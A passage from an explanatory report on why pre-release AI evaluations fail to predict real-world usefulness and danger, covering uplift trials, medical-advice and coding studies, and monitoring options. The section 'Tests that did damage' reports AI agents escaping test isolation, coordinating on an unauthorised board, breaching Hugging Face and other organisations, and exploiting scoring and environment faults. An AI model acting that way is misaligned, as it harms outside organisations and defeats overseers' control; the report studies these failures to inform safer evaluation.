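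SecureBio, which took part in the reanalysis and also made the virology test, has argued against relying on inexperience as a defence. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills. If that is right, a trial based on a difficult route could find no uplift even if novices could manage an easier one. But the trial also gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory and a store of materials. A real attacker would have to obtain these without attracting attention, so even a very high success rate would not have shown that novices could carry out an attack.

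### Patients who ask for advice

Medical studies show more clearly how much of a model's ability is lost when people use it, because the tasks require no difficult manual work. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain doctor-written descriptions of medical situations. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

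| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. In the conversations, users often left out symptoms that mattered, and the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones. Users also didn't always pick out the right condition when a model mentioned it. These problems may help explain the result. The researchers also replaced the human users with simulated patients, as some developers do in testing, but the simulations didn't predict how real people would fare.

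The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. Newer models may ask better follow-up questions, so the figures shouldn't be applied to them.

Sometimes models differ in ways that benchmarks don't detect. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which training models to sound warm raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points. The errors included unsafe medical advice, yet the models' benchmark scores stayed about the same.

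### Code that passes and code that people accept

A model can complete a programming task and still produce code that its user doesn't want. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four open-source maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 solutions that AI agents had written for problems from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests.

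Maintainers are fussy and sometimes inconsistent. They also rejected some changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted, and METR adjusted for this. But the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would revise the work after a reviewer's comments, so METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code.

A gap of this kind reduces a model's usefulness more than its danger. Maintainers have to work with a project's code for years, so they care whether new code is tidy and fits with the rest. A criminal who wants a program to break into one computer can use messy code that works only once.

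METR's best-known trial measured time instead. In early 2025, METR let 16 experienced developers use AI tools on a random half of 246 tasks in projects they knew well. They took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected to save 24% of their time and believed afterwards that they had saved 20%. AI sceptics often cite the result, but few developers would now choose the tools it was based on.

A follow-up that METR reported in February 2026 suggests that AI sped developers up instead. Returning developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Some developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI, and many participants withheld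 tasks they didn't want to do without it. The study therefore missed the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. Such trials become harder to run as the tools improve, because fewer people are willing to work without them.

### Tests that did damage

In the laboratory, medical and programming studies, people got less from the models than the scores suggested. In July 2026, models instead did more in the real world than testing had suggested. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for much of the industry.

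Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations in misconfigured evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In one case, Claude Mythos 5 made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

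Earlier tests had given some warning. In April, AISI had found that Claude Mythos Preview could take over a small, undefended company network. In June, METR had found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in its test environment more often than any other public model. Together, these findings could have raised the worry that a capable model would attack a real system to get a better score. But neither test was designed to show whether hundreds of agents would find a way to cooperate, or whether a developer's isolation measures would contain them.

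Testing had thus become a source of the harm it was meant to prevent. The number of runs helps explain how. Suppose each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a real system. A developer that does 20,000 independent runs then has an 86% chance of reaching one at least once, even though a tester who examined 100 runs would almost certainly have seen nothing.

Customers rarely ask for hacking, so these incidents don't show how often a customer's agent would do the same. But they are stronger evidence than any test on a simulated network that leading models can breach real organisations.

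### General causes and particular ones

Bengio and colleagues use the term *evaluation gap* for the general problem that test results before release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in the world. Poor validity is one reason. But even a good measure of an ability may fail to predict what happens with real users, and no set of tests can cover every way a system might fail, because people put general-purpose systems to so many uses.

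Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, look for causes in more than two dozen cases from education, medicine, software and law. They find three that recur:

1. A convenient measure takes the place of the thing that matters. Programming assistants with high scores for working code left security flaws in nearly 40% of their solutions.
2. A test records performance at one moment and misses what happens later. Students who finish an exercise with AI may remember less of it.
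3. An average hides a group that does badly. A system that predicted medical costs instead of medical need gave too few Black patients extra care.

The list comes from cases in which something had gone wrong, so it can't show how common such failures are. It is more useful as a set of questions to ask about a new test.

Mondal and Bhardwaj would replace scores for a model's output with a measure of how much people gain from it:

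utility = what a person can do after using the system − what the person could do before

They allow two versions of "before", and the choice matters a good deal. Say a programmer finishes 10 tasks a week and gets an AI assistant. Six months later she finishes 13 with it, but only 8 without it, because she is out of practice. The assistant adds 5 tasks a week compared with her unaided work today, but only 3 compared with her work before she had it. The first comparison makes the assistant look better because her unaided output has fallen by 2 tasks a week.

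The general causes explain only some of what happened in the trials and incidents. The case of the Oxford patients fits the first one, because a test of medical knowledge was used in place of a test of medical conversations. Specific errors about DNA, which a newer model may not make, partly held back the novices in the laboratory. The attack on Hugging Face required a specific failure of isolation. A developer can fix a specific cause and then expect the gap to shrink, but a general cause will probably reappear in the next test.

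Mondal and Bhardwaj focus mostly on systems that disappoint their users. Their formula could also apply to misuse, with an attacker as the user, but it would still leave out how many attackers there are and who is defending against them.

### Evidence from people and from use

Four sources of evidence can fill in what a test before release leaves out.

| Source | What it adds | What it misses | Cost and delay |
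|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trials | A fair comparison of people with and without the system | Later models and different users | High cost; often a year or more |
| Staged release | Real use while the developer can still change course | Rare harms, and users outside the first groups | Delayed income; usually weeks or months |
| Usage monitoring | What people try to do, and how often | Copies that run elsewhere, and what users do offline | Permanent staff and software; starts with the first users |
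| Incident reports | Proof that a harm occurred, and often how | Failed attempts and harms that nobody reports | Cheap to collect; arrives after the damage |

An uplift trial is the only one of the four that can show that the AI system caused the improvement. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models came out during it. Teams that can organise such a trial are scarcer than the money to fund one. METR argues that money isn't the main obstacle, since LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million to build. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of government money, according to Hindustan Times, so it could presumably afford several trials.

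A company can't wait a year before each release. METR therefore proposes running trials about twice a year, separately from releases, to check whether the quick tests still predict anything. If a trial finds a large effect, the company tightens the safeguards on a model that is already in use. The plan is sensible for a model that stays on the company's own servers. It fails for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer can't recall them and users can remove the safeguards.

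Staged release and usage monitoring depend on the same control. A developer can give a few hundred trusted customers access first, watch for trouble, and stop the release if it appears. But trusted customers are the least likely to attempt serious harm, so a first month without incidents is better evidence about accidents than about misuse. Monitoring use by the wider public comes closer to measuring the number of attempts at misuse, which no capability test can estimate. Even then, the developer sees only the requests and has to guess which come from students and which from someone planning harm.

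Incident reports are the most convincing evidence that a danger is real, but an absence of incidents is among the weakest evidence that it isn't. In the four-step example, 100 attempts would all fail 98% of the time with the old model and 91% of the time with the new one. A year without a successful attack is almost equally likely with either model, so a government could not infer from it whether the danger had more than quadrupled.
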